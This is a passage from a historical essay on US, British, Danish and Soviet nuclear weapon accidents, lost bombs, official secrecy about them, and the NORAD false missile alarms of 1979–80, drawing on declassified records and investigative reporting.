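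Wellerstein explains part of the silence with the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. The people who build a technology know its weak points, and outsiders tend to distrust it. The people most confident in it are those who use it and see the test results without knowing how they were produced. An Air Force officer who believed the weapons were safe had little reason to report a dented casing to Sandia. Wellerstein also writes that the two sides communicated poorly "sometimes by design". Schlosser thinks officials often classified papers to spare their organisations embarrassment.

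At least one accident record may no longer exist. According to *Broken Arrow Incidents*, a page on The Black Vault, a website that collects released documents, the site's founder asked in 2009 for a summary of Navy nuclear weapon accidents from the 1970s and learned in 2015 that officials had shredded it.

### Damascus, September 1980

The accident that prompted the list of 32 began when an Air Force repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket into the silo of a Titan II missile, as Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The socket fell seventy feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, and the warhead landed in a ditch about 200 yards away.

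Local authorities had most of a night to decide whom to move and how far. The Pentagon's policy on accidents let officials reveal a weapon's presence or keep quiet, "depending upon the possibility of public hazard or alarm". Officials could therefore stay silent to avoid alarm even when the hazard was a reason to warn people. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, the Air Force would not say whether the missile carried a warhead, and Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas, had to press the Pentagon for an answer.

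There was little to keep secret here, because the Titan II was built to carry a nuclear warhead and the people who lived beside the silo knew it was there.

Damascus is still the last entry on the official list. Fires and other mishaps have continued, but Weaver notes that they count as incidents rather than accidents when they do not damage the weapon. In 2008, a maintenance crew checking a faulty sensor in a Minuteman silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming discovered that a fire had destroyed cables leading to the missile five days earlier. Nobody had noticed it. The warhead was unharmed, so the official total stayed at 32.

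### What a count of Dull Swords can show

The Air Force's lowest reporting category covers a wide range of deficiencies. The Black Vault's *Dull Sword Incidents* explains that a report can concern a vehicle that can carry nuclear weapons but has none on board. One released file contains 101 pages on such deficiencies in the F-16 fighter. A total number of reports can therefore include both a worn part on an aircraft with no nuclear weapons on board and a fault in a weapon.

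A high total may also mean that people are reporting honestly. Suppose, with invented figures, that one air wing files 80 reports in a year and another files 10. Inspectors then search both wings without looking at the reports, and find 20 faults in each. At the first wing, 16 of the 20 were already in the reports, which suggests that the crews report about 80 per cent of their faults and have about 100 in all. At the second wing only 2 of the 20 were, which suggests a reporting rate of 10 per cent and again about 100 faults. The two wings are equally safe, but a commander who punished the larger number would be punishing the more honest one. (The estimate works only if the inspectors are as likely to find an unreported fault as a reported one.)

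### The Coulport files

Britain stores its nuclear warheads at Coulport, on Loch Long in western Scotland. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) has no legal power over radioactive matters there because the Ministry of Defence is exempt. SEPA works under a memorandum with the ministry and depends on the ministry's cooperation.

*The Ferret*, a Scottish investigative news site, asked the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) in October 2019 for its files on radioactive problems at Coulport and the nearby submarine base at Faslane. SEPA answered in May 2024. The Navy was not responsible for all of the delay. Kemp (2025), in *Ferreting out radioactive leaks from Trident*, also mentions a cyber-attack on SEPA and a dropped request. SEPA refused to release most of the files covered by a new request, arguing that they could help somebody plan an attack.

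David Hamilton, the Scottish Information Commissioner, read the files himself. In his *Decision Notice 147/2025* (2025), he found most of them general and procedural, and doubted that they were "a threat to anything other than reputations". He ordered SEPA to release everything except building names, exact locations and the timing of repairs, which could help an attacker.

The Navy then tried to limit the release. The Ferret's *Navy made legal threats to try and keep nuclear pollution secret* reports that over nine working days the Navy sent SEPA 130 emails, held five meetings and warned of legal action. The ministry called this a legitimate effort to balance the public's right to know against national security. Hamilton rejected most of the proposed cuts but accepted a few small ones, and said he had not felt pressured. SEPA released 33 files on 5 August 2025.

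The Ferret's *Loch polluted by radioactive waste from nuclear bomb plant* describes records of pipes bursting at Coulport in 2010, twice in 2019 and twice more in 2021. In August 2019 up to 15 cubic metres of water flooded a building where the Navy handled tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, and drained into the loch. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) blamed poor maintenance. A Navy review in 2020 found that about half the components it examined were past their design life. The Navy promised 23 improvements, but two years later SEPA found many of them behind schedule.

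The ministry said there had never been an unsafe release, and SEPA called the level of tritium very low and the risk to the environment "of no regulatory concern". But nobody took a sample until the day after the flood, when most of the water had gone, and it took ten days to discover that the water was radioactive. The files are stronger evidence of poor maintenance at a warhead depot than of harmful pollution. Files released later, covered in The Ferret's *Navy told to remove radioactive waste from nuclear bomb base*, showed a breach of waste-handling rules in 2017 and a backlog of waste that SEPA had twice told the Navy to clear.

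Requests made directly to the ministry have not been met with the same openness. In February 2026 the UK Information Commissioner upheld the ministry's refusal to describe six events at Faslane that had actual or potential consequences for the environment, so the public knows how many there were but not what happened. The Ferret's *Trident problems hidden in ‘more volatile world’* notes that the ministry had given outline accounts of some serious incidents there in 2018. The Commissioner applies UK law, which allows secrecy where release would have an adverse effect on national security, whereas Scottish law requires substantial harm.

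The ministry has said even less about a helium balloon that reportedly crashed in Yorkshire on 4 September 2026. The balloon was meant to lift an emergency aerial for sending launch orders to Britain's Trident submarines. *Ministry of Defence under pressure on Trident balloon accident* (Edwards, 2026) reports that local people filmed it coming down, but that by early October neither the ministry nor the army would comment. Their silence encouraged speculation that a Russian drone had brought it down.

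## Lost weapons and what the public was told

The Pentagon's list of 32 accidents includes several weapons that the United States never recovered, but gives no total. Its entries describe five whole weapons left at sea between 1957 and 1965. The list gives no details of another loss, in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968. The Center for Defense Information thought this was probably the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which most accounts say carried two nuclear torpedoes, and these would bring the total to seven. Other totals differ because some writers also count capsules and broken parts, and some leave out the *Scorpion*.

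| Date | Place | What is missing | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Mediterranean | Two capsules, aboard a B-47 that vanished | Yes |
| July 1957 | Atlantic, off the US east coast | Two bombs dropped from a transport aircraft | No capsules |
| February 1958 | Off Tybee Island, Georgia | One hydrogen bomb | Capsule disputed |
| September 1959 | Off Whidbey Island, Washington State | One anti-submarine weapon | None, according to the Pentagon |
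| January 1961 | Goldsboro, North Carolina | Part of one hydrogen bomb | Uranium |
| December 1965 | Pacific, near Okinawa | One hydrogen bomb | Yes |
| Spring 1968 | Atlantic | Probably two torpedoes | Presumably |

A hydrogen bomb contains radioactive material even without its capsule, because other parts contain uranium. The table leaves out two bombs that crews dropped over water in 1950, because their high explosive went off and destroyed them. At Goldsboro, searchers dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland without finding the missing part. The Air Force then bought the right to stop anyone from digging there without permission. The Pentagon's list openly describes the loss.

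None of the 32 entries describes a theft, and no public record establishes that anyone has ever stolen an American nuclear weapon. Schlosser told Drollette that the military calls the loss, theft or seizure of a weapon an "Empty Quiver." He also mentioned activists who got inside the perimeter of a NATO nuclear weapons depot in the Netherlands in 2014.

### The bomb off Tybee Island

At about two in the morning on 5 February 1958, an F-86 fighter hit a B-47 bomber at 36,000 feet near Savannah, Georgia. The bomber was flying a simulated combat mission. Hurla (2006), in *'Tybee Island bomb' still rests in depths of Wassaw Sound*, writes that the fighter was destroyed and its pilot ejected. The bomber kept flying, but its crew feared that their hydrogen bomb might explode if they crashed on landing, so they dropped it into the water off Tybee Island. According to The Black Vault, the bomb weighed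 7,600 pounds, and several searches failed to find it.

The Air Force told the public that the bomb had carried a lead dummy in place of its nuclear capsule. Most people accepted this until 1994, when the government released 1966 congressional testimony that described the bomb as complete. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, warns that if the testimony is right, an explosion above water could produce a fireball more than a mile in radius.

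The documents from 1958 favour the Air Force's claim that the bomb had no capsule inserted. *Nuclear Bomb Dropped in Georgia* describes the receipt that the AEC used when it handed the bomb over, which states that the commission did not "allow any active capsule to be inserted into it at any time". The receipt also identifies the bomb as an early model with a removable capsule. The Air Force first received the later, sealed model in June, four months after the accident. It repeated in an April 2001 report that no capsule had been inserted.

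A receipt signed at the handover is stronger evidence than testimony given eight years later, but it cannot fully settle whether the bomb held a capsule. It shows what the AEC allowed, and in the same period SAC was putting capsules into bombs on ground alert without the AEC's knowledge. Still, no document shows that SAC did so on this training flight.

The warning about the fireball is poorly supported even if the capsule was there. According to SAC's own history for the first half of 1958, a bomb of this type with its capsule inserted had a 15 per cent chance of producing a nuclear yield of up to 40,000 pounds, or about 20 tons, of TNT if its high explosive went off at a single point. A fireball a mile across would require the bomb's firing system to work as designed.

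The same history contains a more troubling estimate, from a memorandum that Colonel Roland Campbell wrote three weeks before the collision. Campbell estimated a one in five hundred chance of a nuclear detonation if a crew dropped one of the new sealed bombs with its safety pins removed. Crews were supposed to leave the pins in, and Campbell thought the bombs were safe to fly that way. His figure therefore does not flatly contradict the "essentially zero" risk that officials reported to Eisenhower that year, but their assurance held only if the crew had followed the procedure.

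SAC's history describes three B-47 crashes from those months but not the Tybee accident. Its readers had security clearances, so the omission cannot have been meant to mislead the public. The history may have left the accident out simply because the B-47 landed instead of crashing.

The claim that the Air Force hid a complete bomb has not held up so far, although the Air Force helped it persist by taking 43 years to publish a proper account. In 2004 Derek Duke, a retired lieutenant colonel, thought he had located the bomb. *Interagency team checking for H-Bomb lost in 1958* (Garamone, 2004) reports that twenty specialists from the armed services, the laboratories and the Department of Energy went to take water and soil samples at his site. They did not find the bomb.

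### Seventy miles from an island

On 5 December 1965 the aircraft carrier USS *Ticonderoga* was sailing from duty off Vietnam to the Japanese port of Yokosuka. An A-4E attack jet carrying a one-megaton hydrogen bomb rolled off one of the ship's elevators with the pilot inside and sank in 16,200 feet of water. A lifeboat and two escort ships searched for the pilot for about two hours. The ship's officers recorded the accident and its position in the log.

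The public heard nothing about the loss for more than fifteen years. The Pentagon disclosed in its 1981 list that a carrier had lost an aircraft, a pilot and a weapon in the Pacific "more than 500 miles from land", but it did not name the ship.

In May 1989, William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies and Joshua Handler of Greenpeace released the log, which they had found in the National Archives. The Los Angeles Times' *H-Bomb Lost at Sea in '65 Off Okinawa, U.S. Admits* reported that the ship had been 70 miles from the nearest island and about 200 miles east of Okinawa. The United States governed Okinawa in 1965 and returned it to Japan in 1972.

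The Pentagon's spokesman, Dan Howard, told reporters the next day that the island was 80 miles away, probably the same distance in ordinary rather than nautical miles. According to the Deseret News, he said a State Department document had later corrected "500 miles from land" to 500 miles from the Asian mainland. He admitted that the report had never mentioned the island and "was not complete," but said, "There was no cover-up here."

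His explanation makes an honest drafting error possible, since somebody could have measured the distance to China and then shortened the phrase. Arkin called the wording deliberately misleading, but neither he nor Handler produced a memorandum showing that anyone chose it for that purpose. The correction is harder to excuse because it shows that officials had noticed the mistake, yet they did not publicly say how near the bomb was to Japanese territory until the researchers released the log.

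The Navy had a sound reason to keep the exact position secret in 1965. A hydrogen bomb would have been a valuable find for the Soviet Union, even if nobody could then reach it. Howard said that the United States could not work at that depth and had never tried to recover the weapon. But saying only "in the Pacific" would have protected the position just as well as the false distance, which made the accident seem farther from Japan than it was.

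Japan did not allow nuclear weapons in its ports, but the carrier *Ticonderoga* had been on its way to one with hydrogen bombs aboard. Japanese officials never challenged the Navy about such visits, and Washington's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. This suited both governments as long as nobody published evidence. It gave Washington a motive to be vague about the *Ticonderoga*, though that does not prove anyone acted on it.

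The reassurances of 1989 also needed correcting. On the day the log came out, a Navy spokesman said that the bomb posed no threat of releasing radioactivity. By the end of that week, the Defense Department had sent the Japanese embassy a four-paragraph report saying that the bomb had leaked radioactive material but did not endanger the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost H-Bomb Leaked Radioactivity but Is Harmless, U.S. Tells Japan*. That may well be true at a depth of three miles, but the assurance would have been more credible if the Navy had disclosed the leak from the start.

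### Palomares

On 17 January 1966, six weeks after the *Ticonderoga* lost its bomb, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the coast of south-eastern Spain. One bomb came down on land without exploding. The high explosive in two others went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. The fourth fell into the sea.

Witnesses had seen the wreckage fall, so nobody could deny the crash. The Air Force took three days to admit that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, and the government admitted only in early March that one was missing. By then American ships had been searching offshore for weeks. They recovered the bomb on 7 April.

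While the lost weapon lay on the seabed, the *New York Times* published an article on the chances of a nuclear accident. Weaver cites two of the military's public assurances from the article, that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible" and that the chances could be "ruled out completely".

The silence about the missing bomb had a defensible purpose, because the bomb lay in water shallow enough for a salvage crew to reach and a Soviet ship might have got there first. That purpose ended once the Navy had the bomb, and the Pentagon then showed it to reporters in the hope of calming the public.

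The same argument does not apply to the first three days of silence about the bombs on land, because American forces already surrounded those bombs. During that time, people were living beside fields contaminated with plutonium. Crews later shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States.

### Thule and Denmark's secret consent

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard a B-52 over Greenland. The crew of seven bailed out, and one of them died. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven and a half miles from Thule Air Base. The high explosive in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium over the ice.

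This time the Pentagon announced the next day that the aircraft had carried nuclear weapons. The deception was about what the bomber had been doing there. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which banned nuclear weapons from its territory. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published record of American diplomacy, reproduces what the Danish government said within hours of the news. Foreign Minister Tabor said that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that Denmark assumed no American aircraft carried them over it. Prime Minister Krag said much the same. Both acknowledged that an aircraft might have to land there in an emergency.

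Officials in both countries then insisted that an emergency had brought the bomber to Greenland. *Denmark's Thulegate* (Kristensen, 2004), by a researcher who obtained many of the American documents, shows that this was false. The B-52 had been circling above Thule before the fire, on a secret mission to watch over the base's early-warning radar. SAC's bombers had flown over Greenland with nuclear weapons almost every day since 1961.

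American officers had some reason to think Denmark had agreed. In November 1957 the American ambassador, Val Peterson, had asked Prime Minister Hans Christian Hansen whether he wanted to be told if the United States decided to put nuclear weapons in Greenland. Hansen did not say that Danish policy forbade it. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland, Part I* (2025), American officials took his reply as a "green light". The first weapons reached Thule three months later.

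Hansen could thus ban nuclear weapons publicly without quarreling with Washington. He died in 1960, and the United States had no reason to raise the question again. The State Department's historians write that the Danish statements of 1968 "differed markedly" from how American officials understood Danish policy, and that the two governments spent four months negotiating a new agreement. The difference alone does not show that Krag lied, since he could have believed that the stated ban was the actual policy.

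Secrecy about the radar mission had a military purpose, which was to keep the Soviet Union from learning how SAC guarded against a surprise attack on the radar. But SAC could have kept that secret even if no one had told Danes that armed bombers did not normally fly overhead. The emergency story protected the bargain between the two governments.

The clean-up went better because Denmark could press its case. According to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's* (2026), American officials wanted to leave the wreckage on the ice and let it sink when the ice melted. Danish scientists insisted that all of it be removed. The Americans agreed because they might otherwise lose the use of the base. Crews worked in darkness and at temperatures as low as 75 below zero, and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

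Declassified Air Force records revealed the regular flights in 1993, and former workers at Thule, who feared that the contamination had made them ill, pressed for answers. In June 1995 the Danish government gave parliament a four-page report that confirmed the flights and blamed Hansen for tacitly consenting to them. The foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, then met the American Secretary of Defense and assured the press that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground.

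A few days later he received a letter from Washington that proved him wrong. Kristensen describes it in *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government*. The United States had kept four bombs and fifteen sets of non-nuclear components at Thule for about eight months in 1958, and 48 air-defence warheads there from December 1959 to the summer of 1965. Washington warned that it would neither confirm nor deny this information if Denmark published it, but the Danish government published it anyway.

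Even the letter appears to have been incomplete. Air Force documents indicate that fighters at Thule also had nuclear air-to-air missiles in the early 1960s, and a larger inquiry by the Danish Institute of International Affairs reached the same conclusion in 1997. Its researchers had generally satisfactory access to Danish archives but no special access to American ones.

### The bomb that was not missing

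After this history, many people were ready to believe that something was still hidden at Thule. In November 2008 the BBC reported that the United States had abandoned a nuclear weapon beneath the ice. The BBC based its report on 348 American documents and interviews with people who had dealt with the accident. It also said that the US government had concealed the real purpose of an underwater search in the summer of 1968.

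Denmark's foreign minister asked the Danish Institute for International Studies to check. In *The Marshal's Baton*, Christensen (2009) reviewed the documents in chronological order. Six days after the crash, a SAC team had reported convincing evidence that "at least three" of the bombs had exploded, which left the fate of the fourth unclear. Searchers later recovered the gas reservoirs from the tails of all four bombs close to the point of impact, so all four had broken up.

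The amount of plutonium had also raised suspicion. Sceptics assumed that the four bombs had held about 24 kilograms in total, while the authorities said that only about 6 were involved in the accident, which seemed to leave up to three-quarters unaccounted for. Christensen found that bombs of that period typically contained about 2 kilograms each, and handwritten minutes of a meeting in Washington two weeks after the crash indicated about 7.5 kilograms for all four. Most of the apparent gap had come from overestimating how much plutonium the bombs held.

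His argument about the secondaries, the second stages of the bombs, is less direct. Searchers recovered pieces equal to 94 per cent of the weight of three of them. Christensen thinks it improbable that anyone could have collected so much of just three, and concludes that the pieces came from all four. On that reading the total recovered was about 70 per cent:

0.94 × 3/4 ≈ 0.70

A good deal of metal was therefore still missing, but in fragments.

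He concluded that the submersible was almost certainly looking for the uranium core of one secondary, a rod or pipe perhaps 50 centimetres long that he called the marshal's baton. The searchers did not find it, and it may have shattered in the crash or crumbled in the water. He admits that many passages in the documents are blacked out and that some of his conclusions are conjecture. The reservoirs alone rule out a missing intact bomb, whether or not those conjectures are correct.

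William Chambers, a former Los Alamos weapon designer and one of the BBC's witnesses, had carefully spoken of disappointment at not recovering all the "components". A *New York Times* blog then reported that he had been talking about a lost H-bomb.

The BBC's complaint about the search itself is still partly valid. According to The Copenhagen Post (2016), a July 1968 document ordered that the hunt for a "missing weapon part" be kept secret from all foreigners. Christensen replies that Danish and American officials had agreed on the dives in a series of meetings. This shows that Denmark knew about the dives, but not that anyone told the Danes what the Americans hoped to find. The order suggests that they were not supposed to know. Chambers said the searchers had reasoned that if they could not find the pieces, a rival would hardly manage it. Hiding the object from Moscow made sense for that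 reason, but the seabed being searched belonged to Denmark.

### Soviet submarines

As far as outsiders could tell, the Soviet Union lost more nuclear weapons at sea than the United States. In 1989 Arkin and Handler put the world total at 48 nuclear weapons and 11 reactors, and attributed most of the weapons to the Soviet navy. Both researchers campaigned for or worked with critics of nuclear arms, and the Soviet government had published no comparable figures to check theirs against.

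The best-known case is K-129, a missile submarine that sank in the North Pacific in March 1968. The Soviet navy searched for it and announced nothing. American intelligence found the wreck, and in 1974 the CIA raised part of it with a ship that was supposedly built for deep-sea mining. Newspapers exposed the operation the following year. The CIA had kept it secret because the Soviet navy could have driven off the ship. Moscow's silence did not stop the Americans from finding the wreck or raising part of it, and it left the crew's families without an account of what had happened.

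The Soviet government was more open in October 1986, when fire crippled the missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic. It announced the accident within days. The submarine was on the surface, where American aircraft could see it, and the Chernobyl disaster five months earlier had shown how badly an attempt to hide an accident could go.

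## Weaknesses in the systems that carry warnings and launch orders

Nuclear weapons can be dangerous even when all of them are intact and under guard. A false warning can lead a President to believe an attack has begun, and a broken communications link can keep his order from reaching the crews. American officials found both kinds of weakness during the Cold War, and usually told their superiors much more about them than they told the public.

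### How a warning travels up and an order travels down

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, works out whether missiles are heading for North America. In 1980 its main computers were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. A warning then passed through five steps, as Hart and Goldwater explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee:

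1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then track the missile itself. The two methods rely on different physics, so each checks the other.
2. NORAD's computers analyse the data and send the results to SAC, to the Pentagon's command centre and to a reserve centre in Maryland.
3. If something looks threatening or unclear, duty officers at the four posts confer.
4. If NORAD's commander thinks the threat may be real, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
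5. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the President.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on signals that might have meant an attack on North America. Only four alarms reached the fourth step, and none had ever reached the fifth.

A launch order travels the other way, from the President to the crews. Once the President decides to launch, a command post sends the crews a coded message, which they check against codes in a safe before they start the launch steps. If the command posts on the ground are destroyed, an aircraft can send the message by radio.

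The United States had little time to respond to an attack, and every check on a warning reduced that time. A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts that the United States needed to respond.

### Authority given in advance

A surprise attack might also kill the President before he could order a response, so in 1959 Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. This made retaliation more certain, but a commander might also use the weapons after mistaking a broken telephone line for the President's death.

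The public kept hearing that the President had firm control, but Kennedy's national security team knew that he did not. According to Blair, they thought the arrangement was likely to lead to an unauthorised launch and recommended ending it. Kennedy feared that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing at the Defense Department, so he neither withdrew Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones. Blair adds that General Power, who commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, was certain that he could order a launch if he lost contact with Kennedy. Blair cites no document for this, though Power could have drawn that conclusion from Kennedy's silence about the letters.

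Secrecy also made the policy less useful, because Soviet planners who did not know about the delegation could still hope that killing the President would prevent retaliation.

Officials guarded the underlying weakness just as closely. Schlosser later obtained several top-secret studies which, by Blair's account, all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. In the early 1980s Blair worked on a study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment about the country's ability to communicate with its strategic forces. The government classified that study at an extremely high level, with good reason, because Soviet planners could have used a list of the weakest links to choose their first targets. But a frank statement of how serious the problem was, without that list, could have helped the members of Congress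 who voted on money for repairs.

Planners doubted that they could retaliate after an attack, so they came to rely on launching before the first enemy warheads landed. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". A President might therefore have to act on a warning that nobody had time to confirm.

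### The false attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a President would command a nuclear war took off without him. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

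Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a top-secret report. It survives in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) with a covering note from Odom, who was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser. Brown wrote that a simulated attack used for testing had entered the live warning system. He admitted that people had made mistakes, but he found the overall performance reassuring because the officers had used good judgment. He also said the possibility of a repeat "has been eliminated", since nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them first. Brown was too confident, because the new rule worked only if people followed it.

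NORAD never established exactly how the test data got into the warning system. Its commander, General James Hartinger, later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The press had heard a simpler explanation in which one person was at fault for loading the wrong training tape.

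Officials also told reporters that the alarm had been "deemed insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials", in the words of a press report excerpted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The Archive considers this misleading because Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. According to Gates, Odom first reported about 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter.

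Gates heard the story second-hand from Brzezinski, and it may be about a different alarm. On 3 June 1980, false warnings began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time and showed 220 missiles on the Pentagon's screens and 2,020 on SAC's. That alarm fits his account at least as well as the one in November 1979. In December 1979, Senator Hart asked NORAD why it had not told Carter and Brown about the November alarm at the time. The officers answered that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. If Brzezinski's call came in June, the statement to the press may have been true.

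Odom certainly received one such call himself. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how, on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre told him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. He wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The object on radar was a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it. The Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, found the language insulting. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare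 occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

Hart and Goldwater found that until June 1980 there were no records of when computers or communications equipment sent out false data, so nobody could have checked how rare these errors were. NORAD's spokesmen thought they might happen two or three times a year.

### The twos among the zeros

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, except that the number of missiles was zero. In the spring of 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. A field that should have read 0000 could become 0200 or 2020, and the other posts received false warnings of hundreds or thousands of missiles.

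NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no attack. Its officers were responsible for judging whether an attack was under way, but they had no way of seeing what the equipment was sending to everyone else, so others would see this kind of error before they did.

The first false count, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. On 3 June SAC's screens showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes. NORAD then installed a program to catch the error, but on 6 June it failed to stop the false twos, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from the same day, noted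 that this time the President's command aircraft had not moved.

Brown's tone changed on 7 June, when he told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. He still believed that people would catch such errors before anyone took offensive action. He ended by saying that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but would make their repairs with "a minimum of publicity".

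His reason was that further incidents might weaken American confidence in the system or change how the Soviet Union saw it. He did tell the President, and the Senate was able to investigate, so this was not concealment from those in charge. The public heard about the alarms of 3 and 6 June within days, but did not learn of the one on 28 May until 2012.

The Pentagon told reporters that the cause was a 46-cent chip. But in July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had tested the suspect chip and could not make it fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Engineers who examined the chip ruled out tarnish on its pins but still concluded that it was to blame. They were probably right, but a bad chip explains only where the twos came from. The twos caused an alarm because the test message looked like a warning and nobody at NORAD could see it go out.

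To address these design faults, NORAD removed the missile count from the test message, checked outgoing messages against the original data, and installed a display that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. SAC also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

Opinions differed on how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the errors and had only taken steps to protect the bombers. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

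The senators' view fits the events better, since all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. But the errors came at a fairly quiet time. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the Malmstrom episode, argued that the same errors during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have made officers much more nervous. The senators had also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were false, and they asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data.

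### What NORAD and the auditors already knew

NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on a live warning computer before November 1979. Its officers told Hart that they had recommended a separate computer for tests, but that their superiors had refused for "lack of funds". After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, and approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two.

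GAO had been reporting on deeper problems since 1978. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process warnings as they arrived. The computers had so little capacity that NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for its warning system. Four Air Force offices managed the contracts, and only one was at NORAD. The new system was five years late. In 1981 GAO found that NORAD still lacked an overall plan for the system and a reliable power supply for its computers.

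The people who could have fixed these problems knew about them. NORAD's commanders had asked three times for the programme office to move closer to them. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the office that controlled the contracts rejected the idea.

Hart and Goldwater also blamed the law that governed federal computer purchases, because it put a missile warning system through the same procedures as a payroll system. GAO disagreed. It had investigated at the request of Representative Jack Brooks, who had asked it not to seek the Pentagon's official comments. The law was named after Brooks. GAO's main evidence was nevertheless strong, because the purchase had taken the usual 34 months and nearly all the delay came afterwards, when NORAD and its contractors tried to make the computers work.

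By 1985 engineers had fixed the chip and the test procedures, but GAO told the same House committee that year that the state of the system showed "some similarity" to what it had reported four years earlier. GAO also described the earlier events more strongly, saying American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

### Intruders and cyber tests

Designers of the early warning computers had mainly worried about failures, but once military networks were connected to others, officials also had to consider intruders. Blair wrote that a highly classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that outsiders could have gained access to a main radio transmitter that the Navy used to send launch orders to its Trident submarines in the Atlantic. He added that the Navy changed its procedures so that a crew would no longer immediately carry out an order that arrived without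 warning.

Blair is the only source for this story, and he does not name the investigators or quote their report. If he is right, the Navy responded well, because it added a check that did not depend on finding every weak point in the network. He says that the Air Force's Minuteman crews did not get the same check, because a surprise attack might have destroyed their missiles during the delay. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so their crews can wait with less risk of losing their missiles.

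Ordinary equipment faults also remained a problem. In October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force blamed a hardware fault. Such an outage affects both halves of the always/never requirement, because crews can neither launch the missiles nor send the command that inhibits an unwanted launch.

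In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that military testers had routinely found serious cyber weaknesses in weapon systems under development. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and discounted some test results as unrealistic. The finding concerned weapons in general, not nuclear command in particular.

The officials' objection can be fair, because testers sometimes start with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. But testers also have to stop after a fixed time and avoid doing damage, limits that a hostile state doesn't have. A programme manager who thinks a test was unrealistic can ask for a more realistic one. If he sets the result aside instead, his superiors may still believe that the system passed.

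## Inspections and tests that rewarded perfect scores

The Air Force also tests the people who look after its nuclear weapons. In June 2006 inspectors gave their highest rating to both the bomber wing and the missile wing at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Fourteen months later the bomber wing mistakenly sent six nuclear warheads to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for 36 hours.

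### How the Air Force inspected its nuclear units

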